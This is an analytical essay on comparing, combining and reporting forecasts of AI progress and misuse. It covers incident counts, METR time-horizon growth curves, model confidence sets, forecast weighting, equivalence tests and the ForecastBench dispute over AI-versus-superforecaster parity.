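A record of annual damage can't distinguish the two models. But if AI raised the probability of success to 10% in both, X would predict $100 million in damage a year and Y would predict $200 million. Scoring each factor separately would reveal the difference in advance, because X predicts 50 successful attacks a year and Y predicts 100.

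Researchers could measure the probability of success in controlled tests with and without AI, though Murray and colleagues note that such tests are expensive and unrealistic for the most capable attackers. Damage per success could come from insurance claims or victims' reports. The number of attackers is harder to check because criminal groups don't publish their membership, and the number of attempts is uncertain because attackers mostly reveal their successes. Even perfect scores on each factor separately would not show how the factors change together, for example whether attackers who make more attempts choose poorer targets.

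Total damage can still provide a rough check. Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicts a tenfold increase and annual losses don't change, its users can easily review what went wrong. The cyber models leave out any improvement in defenses and assume that attackers have full access to AI's dangerous capabilities. Either assumption could make the damage forecast too high even if the estimate of what AI adds to an attack were correct. Losses could also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as larger ransom payments.

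### Incident counts as a more frequent outcome

Forecasters can instead predict something that happens every month. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents, in which AI contributed to actual harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives the monitor's totals as about 2,700 in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The 2026 figure is equivalent to about 6,900 a year, 50% more than in 2025.

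A forecast of a count should give a probability for every possible number. The simplest choice is a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a steady average rate. If the forecast average is λ and the count turns out to be y, the logarithmic loss is

λ − y ln λ + ln(y!)

The last term is the same for every forecast, so it cancels when one forecast's loss is subtracted from another's. Suppose forecast A expects 400 records in a month, B expects 500, and the actual count is 460. B's loss is lower by 2.65, which favors B by about 14 to 1 after one month.

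That is too confident, because a Poisson forecast with an average of 400 has a standard deviation of only 20, while news comes in bursts and one scandal can produce dozens of related stories. A negative binomial distribution allows for this by adding a parameter k, which makes the variance λ + λ²/k. With k = 16, the standard deviation is about a quarter of the average, and B's lead shrinks from 2.65 to 0.11, or odds of 1.1 to 1. A candidate set should therefore include different assumptions about the spread as well as different growth rates, since a forecast that gets the average right can still score poorly if its distribution is too narrow.

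To build a model confidence set (MCS), a researcher would use each candidate model to forecast every month's count equally far in advance, perhaps by three months. The candidates might include no change, steady growth in records per month and exponential growth. The researcher would calculate each candidate's loss for every month, then run the usual tests, resampling blocks of consecutive months because overlapping forecasts and long-running stories can make losses in nearby months correlated.

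Incident counts could rank forecasts within years instead of centuries. If monthly counts vary by about 25% around their trend and two forecasts consistently differ by 25%, comparing their squared errors on log counts would detect the difference with 80% power after about 39 independent months. The three projections of deepfake incidents by Abraham and colleagues are much further apart and might need only about a year. But the OECD changed its method in November 2024, so only about 24 full months of counts use the current method. Neighboring months are also unlikely to be independent.

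### When the best forecast of reports is wrong about harm

The number of records depends on how many incidents happen and what share of them the monitor picks up. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen every month for two years, and the monitor records 20% of them in the first year and 34% in the second. The count rises from 200 to 340 a month, a 70% increase, about the same as the OECD's from 2024 to 2025. A forecaster who correctly expected no change in harm would score worse than one who expected 70% growth. Collecting more data would make the MCS more certain to eliminate the forecaster who was right about harm, because it selects the forecasts that best predict the number of records.

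Changes in how the OECD records AI incidents can make forecasts of them harder to score. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that since November 2024, AI systems have sorted the news into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the older classifier. In its developers' tests, about 11% of the cases it flagged were false alarms, and it missed about 10% of the real ones. Most of the 2024 total came before the switch to the new method and all of the 2025 total came after it, so the switch may explain some of the increase. The OECD is also reclassifying its older records, so a forecast's score could change years after the month it predicted.

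Long-running stories can also inflate the count. The monitor adds articles to an existing record for four days, and the OECD warns that it is likely to misclassify later ones as separate events. In early December 2026, OECD's *AIM*, the monitor's public page, had two records of warnings by the head of MI6 about Russian disinformation. Another hazard record covered a fund to protect cryptocurrencies from future AI attacks, and another combined Samsung's plans to show a humanoid robot with news about military robots. The count gives each of these records the same weight as an actual case of extortion.

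Dividing by the total amount of AI news would correct for growing media interest, but the resulting share is no better as a measure of harm. Measured this way, incidents and hazards have fallen instead of rising, according to the OECD. If incidents rose by 70% while AI news doubled because of product launches and stock prices, the share would fall by 15%. Media attention also shifts between subjects. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some have gained a larger share of coverage while others have declined or come and gone.

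The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, provides some check on the OECD's count. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that it recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. That is a 55% increase, compared with 70% for the OECD, and the 2025 total is only about a thirteenth of the OECD's. A forecast of 55% growth would be almost exactly right by the AI Incident Database's count but too low by the OECD's. Both counts are also limited by their heavy dependence on published reports. The AI Incident Database's review of February to April 2026 notes that some of its 109 new entries described older incidents, many found through targeted searches of news from southeastern Europe. More searching produces more entries even if the number of incidents stays the same.

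Even a complete count would give every incident the same weight. A thousand frauds that cost $1,000 each do a hundredth of the damage of one $100 million attack, but they add a thousand times as much to the count. The forecaster who best predicts the number of deepfake scams may know nothing useful about the rare attacks that cause most of the damage, let alone epidemics.

A narrower series of incidents would be a better basis for comparing misuse forecasts. Researchers could count only cases of confirmed harm above a certain size, reported by a fixed group of news outlets and sorted by the same method throughout. They could score each forecast against the count published on a date set in advance, so that later revisions would not affect the result. They could also check a random sample of records by hand each month to see whether the share of duplicates and false alarms was changing. To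 find out whether the share of incidents that go unreported was changing, they would need another source, such as insurance claims or a regular survey of possible victims.

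## Combining the surviving forecasts and acting on them

When several forecasts survive, a planner can average them or keep them separate and plan for the whole range. Averaging requires weights, which can be equal or calculated from the data, most often by Bayesian model averaging or stacking.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

The simplest average of K forecasts gives each a weight of 1/K. This ignores how accurate each forecast has been, so it should be possible to do better. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the standard improvement to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. For two unbiased forecasts whose errors have variances s₁² and s₂² and covariance c, the weight on the first that minimizes expected squared error is

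w₁ = (s₂² − c)/(s₁² + s₂² − 2c)

and the second gets the rest. If the variances are 1 and 1.5 and the errors are uncorrelated, the ideal weights are 60% and 40%, and the average has an error variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, which is only 4% worse.

The forecaster has to estimate the variances and the covariance from past errors. If the errors are normal and independent over time, estimating the weights of K forecasts from n outcomes makes the expected squared error larger than it would be with the ideal weights, by a fraction (K − 1)/(n − K). With 12 outcomes, the increase is 10% for two forecasts and 38% for four. In the example, estimated weights would do better than equal weights only with more than 26 outcomes.

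According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), the best weighting schemes are often those that adapt little or not at all to the data. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes two results that help explain it. Smith and Wallis showed that estimated weights can be further from the ideal than equal weights are, and Elliott showed that even the ideal weights often improve too little on equal weights to make up for the error in estimating them. Weights estimated before a change in the underlying process may also be wrong after it.

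Equal weights also have weaknesses. They depend on how the researcher lists the candidates, since adding a second version of the same curve doubles the weight of its underlying idea relative to the others. Averaging also helps little when the forecasts tend to be wrong in the same direction. By the earlier formula for correlated outcomes, averaging three forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 lowers the error variance by only 7%. Growth curves fitted to the same METR results probably have highly correlated errors.

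*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) finds that two sets of weights on the same models must differ widely before the combined forecasts differ meaningfully in accuracy. This is reassuring for forecasts that researchers can score soon, but less so for growth curves, because weights that would have done equally well so far can still give very different dates for a distant milestone.

### Weights calculated from the data

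In Bayesian model averaging, a model's weight is the probability that it is the true one, given the data y:

w_k = p(y | M_k) p(M_k) / Σ_j p(y | M_j) p(M_j)

Here p(M_k) is model k's prior probability, and p(y | M_k) is the probability it gives to the data, averaged over the prior for its parameters. The combined forecast is a mixture of the models' probability distributions in these proportions.

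The weights are very sensitive to the priors for the parameters. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) consider a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 is already nearly flat over that range. Widening it to 100 hardly affects the model's forecasts but divides the model's weight relative to other models by about 10. If the parameter were the bend in a quadratic growth curve, and the quadratic and a straight line had started with equal weights, the quadratic's weight would fall from 50% to 9%. Using Moss's estimated dates for a 125-year time horizon, this would make the average date about a year later.

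Bayesian model averaging also assumes that one of the candidates is true. If none is, the weight still ends up, as data accumulate, on the single model closest to the truth. A common shortcut replaces p(y | M_k) with the product of the leave-one-out probabilities, which makes the weight proportional to e raised to the ELPD score. Moss's four curves differed by up to about 6 points, so the best would get about 400 (e⁶) times the weight of the worst. With the older AI systems included, the gap was 3 points and the ratio would be about 20. Yao and colleagues propose a version that allows for the uncertainty in the scores, but they found that stacking did better still.

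Stacking does not require any of the models to be true. It chooses the weights whose mixture would have predicted the hidden results best, by maximizing

(1/n) Σ_i ln(Σ_k w_k p(y_i | y_−i, M_k))

where y_−i is all the data except result i, no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. With few data, stacking can be more extreme than the methods it replaces. In the earlier example where model Q leads model P by about one standard error, the shortcut gives Q 62% of the weight, but stacking gives it 100%.

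If two models give almost the same probability to every result, nearly all weights score equally well, and tiny differences determine which weights stacking picks. Stacking on forecasts of later releases would at least reward forecasting skill, but there would be only about a dozen outcomes to score.

The last option is to use no weights and report the range from the earliest lower limit among the surviving forecasts to the latest upper limit. This avoids estimating weights, but the range doesn't show which dates are more likely. Adding a forecast can widen the range but never narrow it, so the range can be wide when data are scarce and the tests remove few candidates.

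### Removing models before averaging

Samuels and Sekkel (2017), in *Model Confidence Sets and forecast combination*, tested a compromise: run a model confidence set (MCS) first, then average only the surviving models. An earlier version, *Forecasting with Many Models* (Samuels and Sekkel, 2013), used 126 models of the US economy. Each predicted a variable from its own past values and one other series, such as housing starts or an interest rate. At every forecast date, Samuels and Sekkel ran the MCS on the models' errors over the previous 20 quarters. With only 20 outcomes for 126 models, they could not have estimated ideal weights.

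The table gives the mean squared errors of year-ahead forecasts from the mid-1970s to 2010, with equal weights throughout.

| Variable | All 126 models | Best 10% by past error | MCS survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 4.50 | 3.80 | 3.01 |
| Industrial production | 26.08 | 22.12 | 22.32 |
| Employment | 2.57 | 2.02 | 2.19 |
| Housing starts | 468 | 361 | 373 |
| GDP deflator (inflation) | 1.65 | 1.43 | 1.33 |

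Averaging only the surviving models reduced the error by 14% to 33%. Weighting them by their past accuracy barely helped; for GDP growth, it reduced the error from 3.01 to 3.00. Keeping the best 10% of models did slightly better than the MCS on three of the five variables. But Samuels and Sekkel prefer the MCS because it worked over a wide range of cutoffs, whereas the simpler rule worked well only when it discarded at least 80% of the models.

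The gains came mostly from the years before 1985. For GDP growth, trimming reduced the error by 59% in that period and by 14% from 1985 to 2007. When Samuels and Sekkel compared the averages themselves in a second MCS, the untrimmed average stayed in the 90% set for all five variables, so the improvement could partly be luck. They also chose their cutoff, an MCS p-value of 50%, after seeing which values worked best.

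That cutoff is much stricter than the usual 10%, so it will more often discard a best model. This may be acceptable when dozens of similar models are left to average, but it is a poor rule for a short list. In the earlier three-model example, it would remove B, whose p-value was about 0.40, and leave only A. In simulations by Samuels and Sekkel, trimming helped most when a few predictors were strong and the rest were nearly useless, and it didn't help when all were equally good. A handful of growth curves that fit almost equally well is closer to the case where trimming didn't help.

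### How much of the uncertainty is about the model

If the forecaster mixes the survivors' distributions, the variance of the result has two parts:

total variance = Σ w_k s_k² + Σ w_k (m_k − m)²

The first is within-model variance, the weighted average of each model's own variance s_k². The second is between-model variance, which measures how far the models' means m_k are from the overall mean m. The table applies this to the dates for a 125-year time horizon in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, leaving out the saturating curve for now. The standard deviations are calculated as if each 95% interval came from a normal distribution, although the actual intervals are somewhat lopsided.

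| Curve | Mean date | Standard deviation | Distance from overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | July 2032 | 0.60 years | 1.56 years later |
| Quadratic | December 2029 | 0.94 years | 1.03 years earlier |
| Power law | June 2030 | 1.04 years | 0.53 years earlier |

With equal weights, the overall mean is around the start of 2031. The within-model variance is 0.77 and the between-model variance is 1.25, for a total of 2.02 and a standard deviation of 1.4 years. So 62% of the variance comes from not knowing which curve is right. Using only the linear curve would give a standard deviation of 0.6 years, less than half the combined figure. For the one-month horizon, which is closer to the data, the between-model share of the variance is 47%.

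Adding the saturating curve makes the mean date meaningless, because that curve almost never reaches 125 years and the mean then depends on the date that the forecaster substitutes for "never". If the curve has a quarter of the weight, substituting 2100 gives a mean of 2048, and substituting 2200 gives 2073.

The median moves only from about November 2030 to about October 2031, because the forecast now includes a 25% chance of never reaching the milestone. The chance of reaching it by the end of 2032 falls from a little over 90% to about 70%. The new median and the 70% and 25% probabilities describe the forecast much better than any average date.

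All these dates are illustrative, because newer data have come out since Moss fitted the curves. His linear curve, which reaches one month in September 2028, implies a horizon of about 5 hours in November 2026. METR reported up to 27 hours that month, though on different tasks. With plain exponential growth from 27 hours, at METR's reported rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 125 years in late 2030, nearly two years earlier than on the linear curve.

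### Weights from theory

If the data cannot determine how to weight the forecasts, "your priors rule here," as Moss puts it. The main public dispute is about how much weight superexponential growth deserves.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, originally assigned a 45% probability to superexponential growth in the time horizon, 45% to exponential growth and 10% to slower growth. In the superexponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The project accepts that the recent acceleration in METR's data is weak evidence for superexponential growth and relies mainly on two theoretical arguments.

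The first argument, which METR also accepts, is that a fully general AI would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must eventually become superexponential. The second is that later doublings should be easier because the skills they require largely carry over from one long task to another. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialized knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires planning and noticing mistakes.

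A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied that neither argument supports this particular curve. He fitted two superexponential curves to METR's 2025 data almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He also pointed out that under the project's formula, the starting horizon does not affect when the horizon becomes infinite. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds.

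The project agreed that many curves fit, and it corrected several errors that he and another critic had found. On the nanosecond example, it answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how easy it is to double the horizon depends on how capable AI systems already are. That reply seems fair, but the forecast still depends heavily on the 10%, which nobody has measured. The project also concluded that its 45% had been too low.

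Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argues on the forum LessWrong for giving a superexponential fit no more than about 5%. He objects to extrapolating the acceleration seen so far, which he attributes to reinforcement learning. He expects growth to slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending, as *METR Time Horizons* also predicts. He still thinks growth may well become superexponential eventually, once AI speeds up AI research enough.

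Hilton also has a theoretical argument for exponential growth. When tasks are twice as long, an AI system gets feedback half as often, so training it should take about twice as much computing power. If computing power grows exponentially, so should the horizon. He doubts that very long tasks require few new skills, since someone has to fit the parts together.

In the comments, a forecaster from the AI Futures Project mostly agreed with Hilton about the data but not about the skills. He argued that somebody who can already make steady progress on a project for a million years needs hardly any new skills to continue for ten million. Hilton replied that no complex system is perfectly reliable. If an AI system succeeds at 99% of million-year tasks, it will complete ten in a row only about 90% of the time, so its success rate must keep falling as tasks get longer. The forecaster agreed that this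 is the main reason to doubt that the horizon ever becomes infinite.

The infinite-horizon argument is also weaker for forecasting the next few years than for the distant future. Growth could remain exponential until the horizon reaches 125 years and only then become faster than exponential. The project considers this possible but thinks a late, sudden change is less likely than a gradual one. The argument about skills is more relevant to the near term, but so far it rests on intuition about what long projects require.

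On Moss's dates, the dispute matters less than its tone suggests. If the linear curve gets the remaining weight, giving the two superexponential curves 5% moves the mean from July 2032 to about June 2032, and giving them 45% moves it to June 2031. The difference is 11 months. It can be much larger in the project's own model, which also includes AI's effect on the pace of research.

In 2026 the project began to rely more on another measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. One reason is that forecasts based on uplift depend less on whether growth is superexponential. One of the project's forecasters puts uplift at 2 and expects the excess over 1 to double every five months. Uplift would then reach 20, the level he associates with fully automated coding, in about 21 months. But uplift is harder to measure than the time horizon. His evidence ranged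 from an uplift of 1.04 in a METR study to 4 in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

### Choosing when to act

Suppose that in December 2026 a government is deciding when to build an independent laboratory for testing AI systems. It wants the laboratory running before AI systems reach a 125-year horizon. Building at a normal pace takes 30 months and costs 30 units, while a crash program takes 18 months and costs 70. If the government waits two years to start, building will cost only 20 because the design will be better understood, and the government will spend nothing if progress has clearly stalled by then. If AI systems reach the 125-year horizon before the laboratory is running, the harm is 100 units.

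These numbers are invented. The columns for 2030, 2032 and "never" correspond to Moss's curves, and the quadratic and power law share the 2030 column. Mid-2028 is the earliest date in the quadratic's 95% interval. Regret is an option's loss minus the lowest loss possible on the same date.

| Option | Mid-2028 | 2030 | 2032 | Never | Expected loss, equal weights | Expected loss, 5% superexponential | Largest regret |
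|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash program | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Start now | 130 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 31 | 30 | 60 |
| Start in two years | 100 | 120 | 20 | 0 | 65 | 20 | 90 |

Minimizing expected loss means multiplying each option's possible losses by their probabilities, adding them up, and choosing the option with the lowest total. With equal weights on the four curves, and 1% on mid-2028, the government should start now. With 5% on the two superexponential curves, 70% on the linear curve and 25% on the saturating one, it should wait. If the saturating curve keeps its 25%, the decision changes from waiting to starting now when the combined weight of the superexponential curves reaches 15%. Hilton's 5% is below that threshold and the AI Futures Project's 45% is above it, so their dispute affects the decision. Two people who gave the superexponential curves 20% and 60%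 would both start now, even if they disagreed about the dates.

Minimax regret needs no weights. It selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is again to start now. But a very unlikely case can determine the choice. If the harm were 200 instead of 100, starting now would have a largest regret of 160, in the mid-2028 case, and the rule would select the crash program. With equal weights, starting now would still have the lower expected loss, at 32 against 70.

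A third rule is to be ready by the earliest credible date. Only the crash program would finish by mid-2028, so under this rule the government would choose it whatever it costs. The rule makes sense for cheap precautions and for irreversible harm. For expensive projects, it gives too much influence to whichever candidate has the earliest lower limit, and adding candidates can make the date earlier but never later. Under all three rules, it can help to split the project, so that the government pays for the design and the site now and decides about the expensive construction later.

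### Choosing the next measurement

The variance split also helps decide what to measure next. A measurement separates the surviving models well if their predictions for it differ by more than the uncertainty within each model and the measurement error combined. The result also has to arrive in time. The date of the 125-year horizon has a higher between-model share than the date of the one-month horizon, but it is years further away.

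Suppose the horizon is 27 hours in November 2026. The table compares a return to doubling every 7 months, steady doubling every 3.6 months, and superexponential growth in which the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Growth | Horizon after 12 months | Horizon after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 89 hours | 290 hours |
| Steady exponential | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
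| Superexponential | 390 hours | 37,000 hours |

If the error is a factor of two in either direction, a year of new releases could distinguish the slowdown from steady growth, but separating steady from superexponential growth would take closer to two years. The next year is therefore a good test of Hilton's claim that the recent pace is temporary, but not of the AI Futures Project's curve.

Even the one-year test needs tasks that take people weeks or months. Timing three people on each of 20 one-month tasks would take 60 person-months of work, even if everyone succeeded. Researchers would also have to decide what such a task involves. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) points out that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long work involves other people. None of its tasks includes repeated exchanges with a manager, so it is unclear how much supervision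 a system with a three-year horizon would need.

Timing existing tasks better would take less work. Timing two people on each of the 26 long tasks that METR had not timed in its January suite, at an average of 15 hours per attempt, would take less than five months of work. The timings would help show whether the recent bend is real, though not what happens next. METR (2026) finds that its results depend more on the details of the analysis as AI systems master the suite, so the risk of a false bend is growing. Correcting one modeling mistake lowered the estimated horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and changed those of older systems less.

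Forecasters could also study a field where AI has already gone further. Hilton has suggested measuring time horizons in mathematics, and says that strong evidence of superexponential growth there would count substantially against his argument. He quotes the AI researcher Noam Brown, who observed AI moving from problems that take a person five seconds to ones that take one minute, then ten, then 100, at about one step a year. Brown expected that at this rate AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of mathematics' most famous open questions, in perhaps 2028, but AI solved one in 2026.

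One famous success does not establish a trend, because people hear about the problems AI solves but not about all the ones it attempted. Hilton would also want the study to account for the computing power used on each problem, choose comparable mathematicians to estimate human times, and hold the success rate fixed. Fixing the success rate alone can make a large difference. A commenter calculated that at a rate of about 83%, going from one-minute to 100-minute problems took ten months instead of Brown's two years. Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability has not clearly accelerated, but Hilton notes that such an index could rise steadily while the time horizon grew superexponentially.

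A measurement's value also depends on whether it can change a decision. With equal weights, knowing which curve was right would reduce the government's expected loss from 31 to about 20, so the information is worth at most about 11 units. But the laboratory has to be under construction by June 2027 to be ready by December 2029, the quadratic curve's mean date. Another year of releases would come too late for that decision, but new timings of existing tasks could be ready in time.

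## How to report forecasts that remain tied

The government in the laboratory example could compare its options because it had a separate date from each growth curve. Officials who receive only one date can't do that, and they may not realize that other curves fit the record about equally well. A good report lets readers check how the forecasts were compared and apply their own weights to those that remain tied.

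### What to include

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The outcome, and the tasks or data that define it | METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software |
| All the candidates, who chose them and when | "Best" only means best of the candidates, and someone who has seen the outcomes can pick candidates to suit them |
| The loss | Errors in minutes and errors in doublings can rank the same curves differently |
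| How far ahead the forecasts looked, and the number of outcomes | Accuracy six months ahead is weak evidence of accuracy six years ahead |
| The version and date of the data | Later revisions can change old scores |
| The confidence level and the test | A 95% set can keep models that a 90% set drops |
| The MCS p-value of every candidate, including eliminated ones | Readers can work out which models would survive at another level |
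| Each survivor's own forecast, with its interval | Survivors can agree about the past and disagree by years about the future |

A confidence level makes sense only if the procedure controls its error rate. The rule behind Epoch AI's best-performing sets does not, so anyone using such a rule should describe the rule rather than state a confidence level.

The definition of the outcome can matter as much as the choice of curve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labor. The review also recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict, which is one reason to state who chose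 the candidate forecasts.

### Why one interval or one date is not enough

A 95% interval from a single curve leaves out the disagreement between curves, which made up more than half the variance in Moss's dates for a 125-year horizon. The UN climate panel's *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) warns that experts tend to underestimate this kind of uncertainty. Each interval should therefore be reported with the assumption it depends on, such as "if growth stays exponential".

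Averaging tied forecasts can produce a date that none of them supports. Suppose one model predicts a milestone in 2028 and another predicts it in 2036, each give or take a year. The average is 2032, a date to which both models assign a very low probability. Reporting the standard deviation as well doesn't help much. With equal weights it is about four years, and a reader who assumes a normal distribution would infer a 20% chance that the milestone arrives within a year of 2032. Listing the two forecasts separately avoids this mistake and takes one more line.

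It is also wrong to call the surviving forecasts equally likely. If there were three, each would get a probability of one third, which nobody has calculated. Like equal weights, these probabilities would depend on how many versions of each curve the researcher listed. They would also add up to 1, leaving no chance that all the forecasts are wrong. Analysts can still give probabilities if they present them as their own judgement and explain their reasons.

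### When a tie shows that two models are equally accurate

A test that finds no significant difference between two models does not show that they are equally good. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that the real difference may be negligible, or important but hard to detect with so little data. Telling these two cases apart requires an equivalence test.

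The researcher first chooses a margin δ, the smallest difference in expected loss that would matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large, and the researcher tries to reject it in both directions. With d̄ as the average loss differential, the two statistics are

t₁ = (d̄ + δ)/se(d̄) and t₂ = (d̄ − δ)/se(d̄)

In the earlier three-model example, B's average loss was 0.05 higher than A's over 12 forecasts, with a standard error of 0.058. If δ is 0.10, t₁ is 2.60 and t₂ is −0.87. Showing equivalence at the 5% level requires t₁ above 1.80 and t₂ below −1.80. Only t₁ meets its threshold, so B could still be worse than A by 0.10 or more. The data don't establish that the two models differ or that they are equivalent.

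A 90% confidence interval gives the same answer. The models are equivalent if the whole interval lies between −δ and δ, and here it runs from −0.05 to 0.15. Even an observed gap of zero would not have been enough, because the interval would still have extended slightly more than 0.10 each way. If A and B really were equally accurate, an 80% chance of showing it would take about

n ≈ ((1.64 + 1.28)σ/δ)²

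independent forecasts, where σ is the standard deviation of the differentials. That is about 35 for a margin of 0.10 and 140 for a margin of 0.05.

*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) describes a study that compared two ways of training an AI system, with two training runs each. The average scores were within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, but the study could not show that the methods were equivalent within a margin of 0.01. Knopov and Shvai calculate that with two runs of each method the chance of showing this was about 3%, and that an 80% chance would have taken 12 runs of each, even if the methods were identical. They recommend reporting the interval together with the margin, so that readers who disagree with the margin can apply their own.

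The margin should depend on what the forecast is for. Drug regulators, for example, accept a generic drug as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of its absorption to the original's lies between 0.80 and 1.25. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) suggests that researchers with no practical or theoretical basis for a margin use the smallest difference their study could reliably detect. That would be a bad rule for AI forecasts because scarce data would make the margin too wide. With 12 forecasts, the margin in the example would be about 0.17, more than three times the observed gap. A planner could instead base the margin on how much extra error would change a decision.

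Lakens also lists the four possible results of testing for both difference and equivalence. Each needs its own wording.

| Significant difference? | Equivalence shown? | What to write |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | "The data cannot tell whether A or B is more accurate" |
| No | Yes | "A and B are equally accurate to within the margin" |
| Yes | Yes | "A is more accurate, but by too little to matter" |
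| Yes | No | "A is more accurate, perhaps by enough to matter" |

To call three remaining forecasts equivalent, a researcher must show that each pair is equivalent. Even then, the result applies only to forecasts made as far ahead as those tested. The exponential and superexponential curves that nearly coincide for a year could easily pass an equivalence test on that year's data, but they differ by a factor of 145 after three years.

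### The ForecastBench dispute

In July 2026, two organizations disagreed publicly about what a tie meant. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on the probabilities they give to future events. Half the questions come from data series such as interest rates, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, and three others had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

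Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, replied eight days later in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the benchmark compares AI systems that keep improving with forecasts that superforecasters made once, in July 2024. Those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although experiments have found that teams do better. Good Judgment also argued that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about data series. It suspected copying because one AI system's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the system had been shown.

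Good Judgment had already questioned how stable such results are. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that four Google DeepMind systems ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did in April. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster warning that with enough attempts, some AI system will pass the superforecasters by chance. But by July, 17 entries ranked above them on the early leaderboard, which covers only data-series questions.

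The Forecasting Research Institute had itself disclosed the comparison's main weakness, its reliance on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that becomes less reliable over time. It also said that the results fit parity better than an AI lead, and promised a new round with superforecasters in fall 2026. Good Judgment answered that another round like the last would only give the extrapolation a later starting date, after which it would again become less reliable.

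Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reanalyzed the market questions, which allows a rough equivalence check. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0173 better than the market's (95% interval 0.0016 to 0.0354), based on only 57 settled questions. Cassi's system was 0.0220 better than the market on other questions (interval 0.0055 to 0.0403). If the two results are independent, the 90% interval for the difference runs from a superforecaster lead of about 0.016 to a Cassi lead of about 0.025.

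These data show equivalence only if you consider a difference of 0.025 negligible, and that is larger than the superforecasters' whole advantage over the market. If the margin were half that advantage, the test would need about 17 times as many questions on both sides, or roughly 1,000 for the superforecasters, to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence. It would need fewer if people and AI systems answered the same questions, because much of the luck would then cancel out. It was accurate to describe the test result as "indistinguishable", but claiming "parity" required more evidence.

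The reanalysis also weakens the copying objection, at least for Cassi, because a system that only repeated the market price would have scored no better than the market. But Dominus tested 527 forecasters, and none beat the market significantly after he corrected for the number of tests. He argues that Cassi's system and the superforecasters should be considered separately because others had singled them out beforehand.

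ForecastBench also shows why a report should give the date of its data. On the published scale, where higher is better, the superforecasters' score for market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The scale depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is, and the pool had become harder.

Good Judgment's objections about teams and updating would stand even if the scores were equal, because they concern which forecasters the benchmark measures. Good Judgment pointed to Metaculus, where professional forecasters enter a new competition each season and had led AI systems "by a large margin". By summer 2026, that lead had shrunk to 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). These figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points and a 90% interval from an AI lead of 5.0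 points to a professional lead of 5.5. The interval excludes professional leads as large as those of 2024 and 2025, which ranged from 8.9 to 20 points, but it is too wide to show that the two groups are within two or three points of each other.

When a test finds no difference between forecasters, people who repeat the result often say that the forecasters performed equally well. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) concluded that AI systems could match expert forecasters on the grounds that its ForecastBench results were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, cited ForecastBench and a Metaculus contest for the claim that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best people. The contest is separate evidence, but the ForecastBench tests had only failed to find a difference.

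### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports uncertain forecasts to governments, uses two scales in its 2010 guidance. Likelihood is a probability in words, from "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) through "about as likely as not" (33–66%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%). Confidence is not a probability but a rating of how good the evidence is and how far the sources agree, with five levels from "very low" to "very high". A forecaster can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but low confidence that AI has a 50% chance of reaching some milestone by 2030.

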